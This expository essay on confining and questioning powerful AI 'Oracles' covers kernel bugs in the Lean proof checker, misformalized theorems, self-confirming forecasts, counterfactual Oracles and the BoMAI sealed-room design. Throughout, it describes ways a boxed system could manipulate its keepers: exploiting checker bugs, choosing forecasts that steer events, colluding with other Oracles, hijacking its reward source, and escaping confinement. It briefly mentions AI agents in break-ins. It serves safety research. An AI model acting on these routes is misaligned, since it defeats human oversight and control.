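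Releasing a single bit helps most against a system that shapes its proofs to influence people, because nobody reads the proofs. It does not stop users from doing harm. For example, the secret key to a cipher is a certificate in Fischer's sense, and Fischer says his design could clearly break cryptographic systems. It also does not help with truths that are dangerous whoever finds them. The worry about small changes is well founded, since Alice made one when she let her prover suggest theorems. The questioner called bugs in the checker a failure but probably not a danger. People have since found several such bugs in the most widely used checker.

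### When the checker accepts a false proof

Lean is the most popular proof system among mathematicians. It is based on type theory and Alice's checker on set theory, but logicians can translate between the two with some extra axioms, so Lean is a fair stand-in for her checker. Every Lean proof has to pass the kernel, a small core program, and people increasingly have nothing else to rely on. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and runs to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which AI had generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

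A 1 from the checker can mislead the keepers even if the box is perfect. The kernel may have a bug and accept an invalid proof. Or the proof may be valid, but the formal theorem may differ from the one the keepers had in mind. Better software can fix a bug in the kernel, but it can't detect that the keepers formalized the wrong theorem.

In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs, each of which could let a maliciously built file get a bogus proof of any statement accepted, including a contradiction. Patrick Hulin found one of them with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's notes for the 22 July release that fixed it. This bug had little practical effect, because anyone able to exploit it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. It also did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend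 for checking proofs from a possibly dishonest source. According to comparator's page on the package index Reservoir, the user puts the theorem in one file and lists the permitted axioms, and the proof comes in a separate file. The user can also have a second kernel check the result.

The other bug did affect comparator. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. According to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance on 25 July, and Lean accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, which showed that the fault was in Lean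 and not in the conjecture, and reported it. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did not have Lean's bug, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which the current version had already fixed. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. De Moura argues that independent checking still works, since defeating it took separate bugs in two programs, but that users need to keep both programs up to date. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) gives the same advice to anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs.

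In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew the opposite lesson. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel, and he warned that the second checker may fail too. He argued that a smaller kernel is better protection. Lean's kernel has many built-in features that other systems derive from a few basic principles, and a derived feature can't introduce a contradiction. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two provers with very small kernels, or Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light.

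Evidence on the other side came within days. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. The notes for the August release, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list one more bug that, like the Collatz one, affected users of comparator who did not also run an external checker. By September, Selsam had used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to make Lean accept a contradiction. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that nanoda also accepted the false proof in one of the three cases. Lean4lean, a third checker, is thought not to have had that bug, but it did have the Collatz bug because its author had copied the relevant part from the official kernel.

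A second proof checker helps when its mistakes differ from those of the first, and nobody knows in advance whether they do. Two checkers will probably catch an accidental error in a proof, because it is unlikely to fall exactly where both are wrong. But a boxed system that wanted a false proof accepted would search for a mistake the checkers share. Adding more checkers would make that search harder, though we would still not know how hard it is.

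Mathematicians could open the Collatz file and see what was wrong with it, but the keepers of a provability oracle would have received only a 1, and the thermite would have destroyed the file. They could protect themselves by running several checkers inside the box and releasing a 1 only if all of them agreed. The box should not report disagreements, because "the checkers disagree" would be a third possible output and would raise the system's output freedom from 1 bit to about 1.6.

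A wrongly accepted proof leaves the system in the box and gives its keepers one bit, as planned, but the bit is wrong and the system chose it. With a sound checker, a theorem without a proof can only give 0, while a faulty checker lets the system pick 0 or 1. The consequences depend on how people use the result. A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture might waste some mathematicians' time. A false proof that a control program never lets a reactor overheat might persuade people to build the reactor, and the system would then be steering events through its output. Gopal Sarma and Hay (2017) made much the same distinction in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*. They argued that flaws in a mathematical oracle are not inherently risky while people use it only for mathematics, but may become dangerous when it is part of a larger and more general system.

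A proof file that damages or takes over the computer checking it would be a different problem, because confinement itself would have failed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes putting Anthropic's 13 million lines of code in a sandbox before compiling them, because code written by an AI could in theory delete the user's files. A provability oracle needs the same precaution, so its checker belongs inside the box.

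Since October 2026, Lean's users have had much better checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, and the official kernel checked the proof. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not faults in the software that compiles and runs it. To guard against those faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. An error would now have to appear in two unrelated compilers to get through. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the theorem Alice had wanted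 to ask about.

Breitner (2026) also reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. This is reassuring about the agents mathematicians work with now, but it is weaker evidence about a boxed system, because people build boxes for systems that might try to exploit such bugs unasked.

### When the theorem is not the one people meant

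Improving the kernel doesn't help if the keepers write down the wrong theorem. Xena gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but omits the word "positive". Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. A provability oracle would return 0 for it however capable the prover was. If the keepers asked for a proof of its negation, they would get a 1 and might wrongly announce that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

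The reverse mistake, a formal statement that is much easier to prove than the real one, is harder to notice because the result is what people hoped for. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Miltiadis Karazoupis wrote such a statement on purpose. The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equality with a subtraction, and in Lean's natural numbers a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero. The primes 3 and 3 therefore counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernels that checked the proof correctly accepted it, because it was a valid proof of the altered statement. In a separate count over 999,998 even numbers, the supposed solution was wrong for all but one.

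A specialist can spot a slip like this in a short statement, but many statements are long. Formally stating the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's standard library. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the rarest groups, and thought that by far the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

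That is reasonable evidence when the prover is honest, since a mistaken definition would usually make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. It is weak evidence when the prover is a boxed system that may have aims of its own, especially if that system wrote the definitions. A prover that can choose what the words in a theorem mean has much of the freedom that Alice gave her prover when she let it suggest theorems. Her design therefore requires people to write or check every definition the theorem depends on, in addition to having the theorem chosen beforehand.

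Leaving the translation to an AI brings the same risk. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between producing some Lean proof of a theorem that people have already stated correctly and translating a whole mathematical text faithfully. The checker can confirm the first but not the second, because an AI can change the meaning of a passage until the result compiles. They prove that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. They also argue that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof it accompanied. Such a mismatch doesn't invalidate the formal theorem, but it means the checker hasn't verified the written proof.

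Sometimes the formal theorem is weaker than the intended one. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and by Xena's count the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, while its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself. But keepers who receive one bit would know only that the checker had accepted the code, and could easily believe that it had confirmed the conjecture.

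For questions outside mathematics, the keepers have to model part of the world before they can ask for a proof about it. To learn whether a bridge will stand for a century, they would write a mathematical model of the bridge and ask for a proof that the modeled bridge stands that long. If the model leaves out rust, the proof can be valid and the real bridge can still fall down, even if the system did nothing wrong. The checker can't detect the omission, because it only checks the proof against the model.

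## Questions about the future, and answers that make themselves true

Keepers who can't write a trustworthy mathematical model of a bridge could instead ask the system whether the bridge will still be standing in ten years. They need no axioms for that question, and they can check the answer by waiting. But a forecast can change the outcome, even though forecasting looks like a passive task. If the system forecasts that the bridge will fall, engineers will reinforce it and prevent the collapse.

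Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, mentions a family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success. Forecasts can also coordinate whole industries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became the schedule chipmakers tried to keep. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

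People already act on forecasts made by AI. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting the founder of a company whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

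### A forecast that confirms itself

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a simple example in which a company's profit depends partly on what people expect it to be:

actual profit = 0.7 × (profit if nobody had heard a forecast) + 0.6 × forecast

Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody heard a forecast. If the Oracle predicts 6, investors and customers respond, and the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The Oracle could correct itself and predict 7.8, but then the company would earn 8.88. Each correction raises the profit by less than the last, until the forecast reaches 10.5. The company then earns 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, as predicted.

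A forecast like this, which comes true once people know it, is self-confirming. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy will predict 10.5, even if it has no goals involving the company or leaving its box.

A self-confirming forecast can be far from what would have happened without it. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a 2019 post, Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks the charity to predict the gift before handing it over. If the donor gives one pound less than whatever the charity predicts, the only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor gives one pound more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque doesn't affect the accurate prediction in either case.

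Armstrong admits that real donors hardly ever behave like this. He thinks large effects are more plausible when a forecast makes people change their plans. The owner of a small, profitable company might hear a forecast of zero profit, conclude that the AI has foreseen some disaster, and close the business, which would make the forecast correct. Armstrong fears that a system could start with slight effects like those of ordinary market forecasts and gradually learn which predictions change people's behaviour in ways that most improve its score.

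### Choosing among several true answers

Some questions have more than one self-confirming answer. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. Readers who see a high forecast are more likely to withdraw their money. In the example, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make the actual probability of a run match the forecast.

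The system's choice among them depends on how its keepers score it. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest forecast the best expected score. A common one penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. But the guarantee that honesty scores best holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the result. Applying this penalty to the bank gives the following figures.

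| Forecast chance of a run | Actual chance after the forecast | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The Oracle does best by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly inaccurate, but it makes a run so likely that the Oracle loses less than it would by giving any of the three accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast is self-confirming but a different one scores better.

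Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that proper scoring rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is easier to predict, so a forecaster that can influence events gains by making them more predictable. Ordinary training doesn't directly teach a model to do this, because it compares answers with outcomes that are already fixed. Hudson lists several ways it could happen anyway. For example, a model might learn to compare possible answers by their expected scores, or it might learn from historical data and then infer, once in use, that its answers have effects.

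One remedy is to train the forecaster without rewarding it for influencing the outcome. The trainers hold the observed outcome fixed, adjust the forecast to match it, publish the new forecast and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such procedures lead to self-confirming forecasts under suitable conditions. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% falls to 10%, and one that starts at 70% rises to 90%. The final forecast is honest and nobody has steered towards it, but whether the bank is likely to survive depends on the arbitrary starting point.

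### The counterfactual Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual Oracle avoids the feedback by getting its reward only for answers that nobody reads. It works as follows:

1. The keepers ask for some quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the Oracle produces an answer, o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call hiding it an erasure, and it happens with a small probability.
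3. If there is no erasure, the Oracle gets a reward of zero and the keepers shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic grader waits until F is known, compares it with o and gives the Oracle its reward.

Let E stand for the erasure and S(F, o) for the score under a proper scoring rule. The Oracle's expected reward is

(probability of E) × (expected value of S(F, o), given E)

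The probability of erasure is a fixed number, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. The Oracle only has to maximize its expected score in the cases where nobody reads the answer. Because the penalty is squared, the best answer is the expected value of F given erasure, written 𝔼(F | E). For example, if the company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 has an average squared error of 4, while an answer of 5 has an average of 5. Since nobody reads o in an erasure, F can't depend on o, which removes the feedback. In the earlier example, the Oracle answers 6.

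The Oracle gains nothing from writing an answer that would persuade someone to release it, because an answer can only persuade someone who reads it. Unlike the low-bandwidth Oracle, which chooses from a short list, this one may write as much as its keepers like, so the design depends on giving it no reason to misuse that freedom.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the arithmetic on 26 fictional companies. With no forecast, the first company would earn 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. When people heard a forecast, the formula above set the profit. The Oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It received a company's name, predicted its profit, and learned only from erasures.

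During training, the network's average squared error on unread answers fell to zero. Its error on answers people read levelled off above zero, because it was predicting what would have happened if they hadn't read them. According to the formula, once the network has learned the unread profits perfectly, each company whose forecast people hear earns 30% more than predicted. This makes the average squared error about 19 if the keepers ask about every company equally often. A network this simple could not have planned to manipulate anyone, so the experiment illustrates the incentive but doesn't test whether a capable system would act on it.

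### What the keepers have to guarantee

In this design, the grader has to work without human judgement, so the keepers can only ask questions whose results a machine can look up or measure. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must test the treatment after an erasure. Otherwise the Oracle has no incentive to answer that question correctly.

The grader also has to resist tampering. A system that could alter the recorded profit, or the program that compares it with the forecast, would have an easier way to get a high score than forecasting well.

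After an erasure, the keepers must not ask a second Oracle the same question. If they did, the first Oracle could anticipate how people would respond to the second one's answer. Its own best answer would then take that response into account, and the erasure was meant to exclude such influence. The keepers therefore have to go without an answer occasionally, even when they badly want one. They could make erasures rarer, but the Oracle would learn more slowly. At one erasure in a hundred questions, it gets one training example for every 99 answers they can use.

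### Questions that survive being answered

A low-bandwidth Oracle has no erasures, so its keepers need questions that are safe to answer in public. The easiest are those whose outcomes don't depend on whether anyone knows the answer, such as next week's weather. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow "top-answer preserving" questions, where the answer that would earn the most reward if nobody heard it is still the best answer when people do hear it.

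Suppose the Oracle has to name the share that will rise most this week. Without any announcement, share A would rise 9% and share B 8%. If naming a share adds half a percentage point to its rise, A stays ahead whichever one the Oracle names, and the question is top-answer preserving. If naming a share adds 5 points, naming A would make it rise 14% against B's 8%, while naming B would make it rise 13% against A's 9%. Either answer would then be correct, and the Oracle's choice would decide which share did best. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this second kind of question the worst to ask. To avoid such questions, keepers need to know roughly how strongly people will react to the answer, and they may have little evidence of that when the forecaster is new and unusually trusted.

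### Forecasts that depend on the response

Some questions have no answer that stays correct once people hear it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified Covid example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Officials impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large wave is above one half. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave comes. A forecast above one half is therefore wrong because no wave comes, and a forecast of one half or less is wrong because one does.

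Asking for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, solves this problem. The forecasts "no wave" with distancing and "a wave" without it are then both correct, whatever the officials decide. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of pollution. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it is conditioned on.

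But only one of the two forecasts gets tested, and the forecaster can exploit this. Hudson recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. The keepers will take whichever looks better. If the forecaster is honest, they will choose the first action, and the forecaster's expected squared-error penalty is 0.25. If it instead claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, they will choose the second, the false claim will never be tested, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

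Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by how much better it does than the other. Pushing the keepers towards an easy prediction helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. Hudson tested this with neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. With ordinary scoring, the networks became very accurate about the chosen action but worse overall, and the benefit to the user soon stopped growing. Competitive scoring kept both accuracy and benefit rising, and also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. The main theorems assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption outside a simulation.

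Another option, from Boeken and colleagues, is to reward the forecaster partly for how well things turn out for the people making the decision. Those people then have to put a number on how good each outcome is, and few keepers could do that reliably for the questions they most want to ask.

### The search for good questions

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would be safe and useful to ask a counterfactual or low-bandwidth Oracle. His announcement, *Contest*, explains how either kind could help to choose which research project to fund. With a counterfactual Oracle, the keepers would promise to fund two random teams after any erasure and compare their results.

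*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* announced in June 2020 that Wei Dai had won the $350 prize for counterfactual Oracles. One of his ideas was to have the Oracle predict the best future posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. After an erasure, researchers would write their posts as usual, and a program would measure how closely the prediction resembled the most popular ones. The rest of the time, researchers could read the predicted posts without waiting for anyone to write them. Wei Dai also pointed out that, under a related proposal to predict future news, the Oracle could not warn of any disaster bad enough to destroy the Oracle or its grader.

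Two people shared the $350 prize for low-bandwidth Oracles. William_S suggested giving the Oracle a plan for building a safe AI and a list of possible criticisms, and asking which criticism most deserved thought. The keepers would spend equal time on that criticism and a random one, then reward the Oracle if its choice proved more useful. In Wei Dai's entry, the Oracle would say where on Earth to look for evidence of the most serious crime in progress. Searchers can check such an answer, but it is not very low-bandwidth, because picking out one of the roughly 1.5 trillion ten-metre squares of land on Earth takes about 40 bits. Wei Dai said that the method could support a "minimally intrusive police state".

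Armstrong divided the remaining $300 among ideas that didn't quite work and useful criticism. Half went to cousin_it, who had found a flaw in their own proposal. In that proposal, the Oracle predicts the most useful message its keepers would want to send back from a week in the future. But if a hostile AI came to power during that week, it might write the message instead. An honest Oracle would then give the hostile AI's message to people in the present, while they still had time to prevent that AI from arising. If people in the predicted future also used Oracles, messages could come from more than a week ahead, passed back from one Oracle to the next.

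The participants agreed that such a chain could be broken by not using Oracles after an erasure for as long as the erased forecast reached into the future. That still leaves the danger from a single Oracle. Wei Dai replied that the hostile AI would have to spend effort influencing a world other than its own, and that using such Oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances. The objection is strongest for long, free-form answers, which give the future author much more room to influence readers than a forecast of one company's profit does.

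### A familiar method under another name

During the contest, Wei Dai began to suspect that the counterfactual Oracle was a complicated way to do ordinary supervised learning, in which a model makes predictions and training adjusts it towards the correct answers, called labels. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, published that September, he argued that an erasure means choosing the current question as a training example. The choice must be random and come after the model has answered, and nobody must see the model's answer while producing the label.

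Paul Christiano had made much the same comparison in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. In the usual workflow, developers collect data, train a system and then put it to use, by which time the data may be out of date. Selecting training examples at random during use keeps them current. The system also can't tell a training question from a real one, so good behaviour on training questions is evidence of good behaviour on real ones.

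The comparison makes the design look more practical, because developers know how to do supervised learning. But the design also shares that method's unsolved problems, and Wei Dai thought it misleading of Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs safe. The training might produce a system that pursues something other than a good score on the current question. A hostile government or AI might gain control of the grader, and an Oracle that foresaw this would give the answers the new controller wanted to reward. A poor imitation of human researchers might also resemble a person with inhuman values.

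One reader argued that the grader is a physical machine, so making it hard to tamper with raises the same difficulties as building a box. Christiano replied that the standard training method, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error, doesn't reward a model for tampering. He thought the real uncertainty was what sort of system the training produces. During the contest he had made a similar complaint about the whole discussion, that showing manipulation would not raise the reward is different from showing that training will find a model that doesn't manipulate. The derivation of 𝔼(F | E) shows only that manipulation would not raise the reward.

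### When there is more than one Oracle

Erasing one Oracle's answer doesn't hide any forecasts that other groups publish about the same thing. A reader of Wei Dai's post pointed out that the Oracles would then learn from each other's influence. Suppose ten groups forecast the profit of the company that would have earned 6, and investors follow the average. When one group erases its answer, the other nine still move the profit. Each Oracle learns to predict the result, and all ten end up forecasting 10.5, the figure that the erasures were supposed to prevent.

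This is more likely if the Oracles reason in similar ways, and there is some evidence that current AI forecasters do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions with known results to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and Spiro calls the three "a single oracle with noise". Spiro also tested whether AI had influenced the crowd forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, after ChatGPT appeared. The analysis found no detectable effect after allowing for people moving towards the truth, but with 179 questions it could easily have missed a small one. The models in the study are also much weaker than those that now compete with professionals.

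Oracles that understood their situation might go further and cooperate. A counterfactual Oracle cares only about the occasions when its own answer goes unread, but people may still read another Oracle's answer on those occasions. Each could therefore shape its answers to help the other. An Oracle answers before the random draw, so helping the other might make its graded answers less accurate, though perhaps only slightly. The Oracles would not need to exchange messages if each could work out how the other reasons and expected it to help in return. Low-bandwidth Oracles might also cooperate by each contributing part of a harmful message, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of two 5-bit answers.

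Competitive scoring does not rule this out. In Hudson's scheme, one forecaster's gain in score is the other's loss, but two forecasters that both valued something else, such as release, could still gain together.

The argument assumes that Oracles can model each other accurately and have goals beyond those ordinary training is known to produce. None of these sources reports such cooperation in practice. Counterfactual Oracles would have no opportunity to cooperate this way if a shared random draw made every group hide its answers on the same occasions, because no Oracle would then earn a reward while people were reading another's forecast. The same draw would bring the ten profit forecasts back to 6. But it would work only if every influential forecaster joined, including companies that make money by publishing forecasts or trading on them, and they would all have to do without their forecasts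 at the same time.

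## Whether a narrow task gives a system a reason to leave

The designs for forecasting Oracles assume that a system might want something outside its box. Many people who are new to the subject doubt that this applies to a system with a narrow enough job. A machine that only proves theorems, they reason, cares only about theorems, and it can prove those where it is. The reasoning has three premises:

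1. The system's aims match its task.
2. The system can complete the task inside the box.
3. Nothing outside the box would help it do so.

If all three conditions hold, the system gains nothing by leaving. A program that adds up a column of figures easily meets them. But such a system may also have no reason to stay, so if finishing the task leads through a gap in its confinement, it may go through.

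### More computing power helps with hard problems

The premise about outside help is the easiest to dispute. Suppose a prover is looking for a 12-step proof, with 10 plausible moves at each step, which makes 10¹² candidates. A machine that tests a million candidates per second would need nearly twelve days to test them all. If the keepers allow one day, it will cover about 9%, while a dozen such machines would cover everything in time. Access to other people's computers would therefore help a prover that aims to find the proof.

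Real provers search far more cleverly than this, but a hard theorem takes a lot of computing power even with a clever search. Keepers also have little reason to give a powerful, untrusted system a theorem that a small search would settle, so the premise is most doubtful for the tasks for which people most want a boxed system. Some statements also have no proof from the given axioms. A prover can't always tell when it has been given one, so it might still expect more computing power to help, however much it already had.

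*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a more direct motive for leaving. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that maximize a reward, which people provide when it does well. If it could control the source of the reward, it could give itself the maximum for the rest of its existence. The paper calls this reward hijacking and describes it as "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". Such a system would have a reason to leave even if its task were easy, because people outside the box could always cut off the reward.

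Both arguments assume that the system knows there are computers and people outside its confinement and can plan how to reach them. A prover trained only on formal mathematics might know none of this. More computers would still help it, but it could not think of getting them. The danger therefore depends on what kind of system does the proving.

### A restricted task doesn't mean a restricted mind

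A restricted task limits what a system may send out of the box, but not what it knows or can think about. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe separate precautions: developers can narrow an AI's knowledge to one field, narrow its range of actions, or stop it from planning far ahead. Telling a general-purpose model to output only proofs limits only its actions.

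The system's aims may also be broader than its task. Bengio and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an AI learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour during training and testing but different behaviour later. Suppose developers reward a prover whenever the proof checker outputs 1. The prover's learned goal might be to find proofs, or it might be to make the checker output 1. As long as a correct proof is the only way to get a 1, nobody can tell from the prover's behaviour which goal it has learned. The two goals lead to different behaviour when the prover finds a bug in the checker or meets a theorem it can't prove.

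Yudkowsky has argued both for and against a safely narrow prover. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a forum post, collects his remarks from a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky said that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem, only slightly beyond human reach, were enough to save the world, people might try to build what he called a shallow mind. It would memorize a huge number of simple proof patterns by practising against itself, and search very widely to make up for its lack of deep understanding. It would need an outer program to direct the search, as the game-playing system AlphaZero has, but that program might not need to be reflective, meaning able to reason about itself. Yudkowsky was not sure this would work and said only that his model of intelligence did not rule it out. He also said he would not know how to build such an AI "without killing everybody".

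Yudkowsky's warning concerns how people do mathematics. "Human math is very much about goals", he said, because people set out to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. People also do mathematics with mental abilities that evolved for making stone tools and dealing with other people. He thought that anyone who understood what those abilities have in common would find it more plausible that skill at proving theorems could spread to toolmaking and manipulation.

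The human example is weaker evidence than it looks, because evolution never selected people for proving theorems. People prove them with abilities that evolved for something else, and a machine trained on proofs from the start might do it differently. But the point about goals doesn't depend on human history. To work through a long proof, a prover has to choose intermediate results worth proving, and a plan to leave the box would also require choosing steps towards a distant result.

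### What today's AI mathematicians are like

Mathematics reached a superhuman level without a shallow prover. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) says he thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

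Claude is a general language model that writes software, gives advice and, in security tests, breaks into computers. Claude models carried out the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is similarly general. It helped find one of the bugs in Lean's kernel and took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where it accounted for about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

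These examples don't refute Yudkowsky's suggestion, since a shallow prover might still be possible. But keepers who want the strongest prover available today will probably box a general model, which has learned about networks, passwords and people. It may have no reason to leave, and Breitner's experience with AI agents in Lean is mildly reassuring, but the next model could behave differently on the same task.

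### Ending the episode before the door opens

Keepers who can't prevent a system from learning about the outside world can try to make that world useless to it. An episodic reward, which depends only on the current question, partly achieves this. Cohen and colleagues combine such a reward with a sealed room in a design they call Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

The computer stands in a room with a human operator and one door. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends first, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every step that remained. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize

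expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + ... + rₘ)

where the r's are the rewards for the m steps of the current episode. Rewards in later episodes don't count.

If an episode has 10 steps and good work earns a reward of 0.8 per step, BoMAI can expect a total of 8 by working to the end. Suppose that after step 4 it could persuade the operator to leave and start something that would eventually give it control of all its future rewards. It would collect 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 for the first four steps and 0 for the remaining six. A system that counted later rewards might prefer this, but BoMAI counts only rewards within the episode, so it would do better to keep working.

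The design also fixes a gap in the low-bandwidth Oracle. When an Oracle names a share and its keepers grade the choice a week later, the answer can affect the world before the reward arrives. BoMAI's operator has to decide the reward inside the room, before anyone can act on the answer. This rules out forecasts and any other work whose quality only shows once people use it, but still allows proofs and arguments that the operator can judge on the spot.

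Cohen and colleagues then point out a flaw in this reasoning. The operator has given all the rewards by the time the door opens, but they are stored as numbers in a computer's memory, which someone could change afterwards. BoMAI has to learn how the world works from experience. If nobody has ever altered the memory, its experience fits equally well with the theory that the reward is what the operator types and the theory that it is what the computer ends up storing. A system that believed the second theory would have a motive to influence what happens after the operator leaves. The researchers conclude that a diagram showing no incentive to affect the outside doesn't prove that the system will behave as if it had none.

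The remedy is to make BoMAI favour theories that need little memory. BoMAI starts with a large collection of theories and plans with whichever is currently most probable. Each theory gets a starting weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where ℓ is the amount of memory the theory may use to work out what happens during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Memory used between episodes is free. A theory in which the outside world affects the current rewards has to keep track of the outside world during the episode as well as the room, so it should need a larger ℓ. If it needs 20 more units, then with β = ½ it starts with about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have. With β = 0.1, the factor is 10⁻²⁰.

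The paper proves that BoMAI will eventually plan only with theories in which its actions can't affect its rewards through the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. It also proves that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some early episodes.

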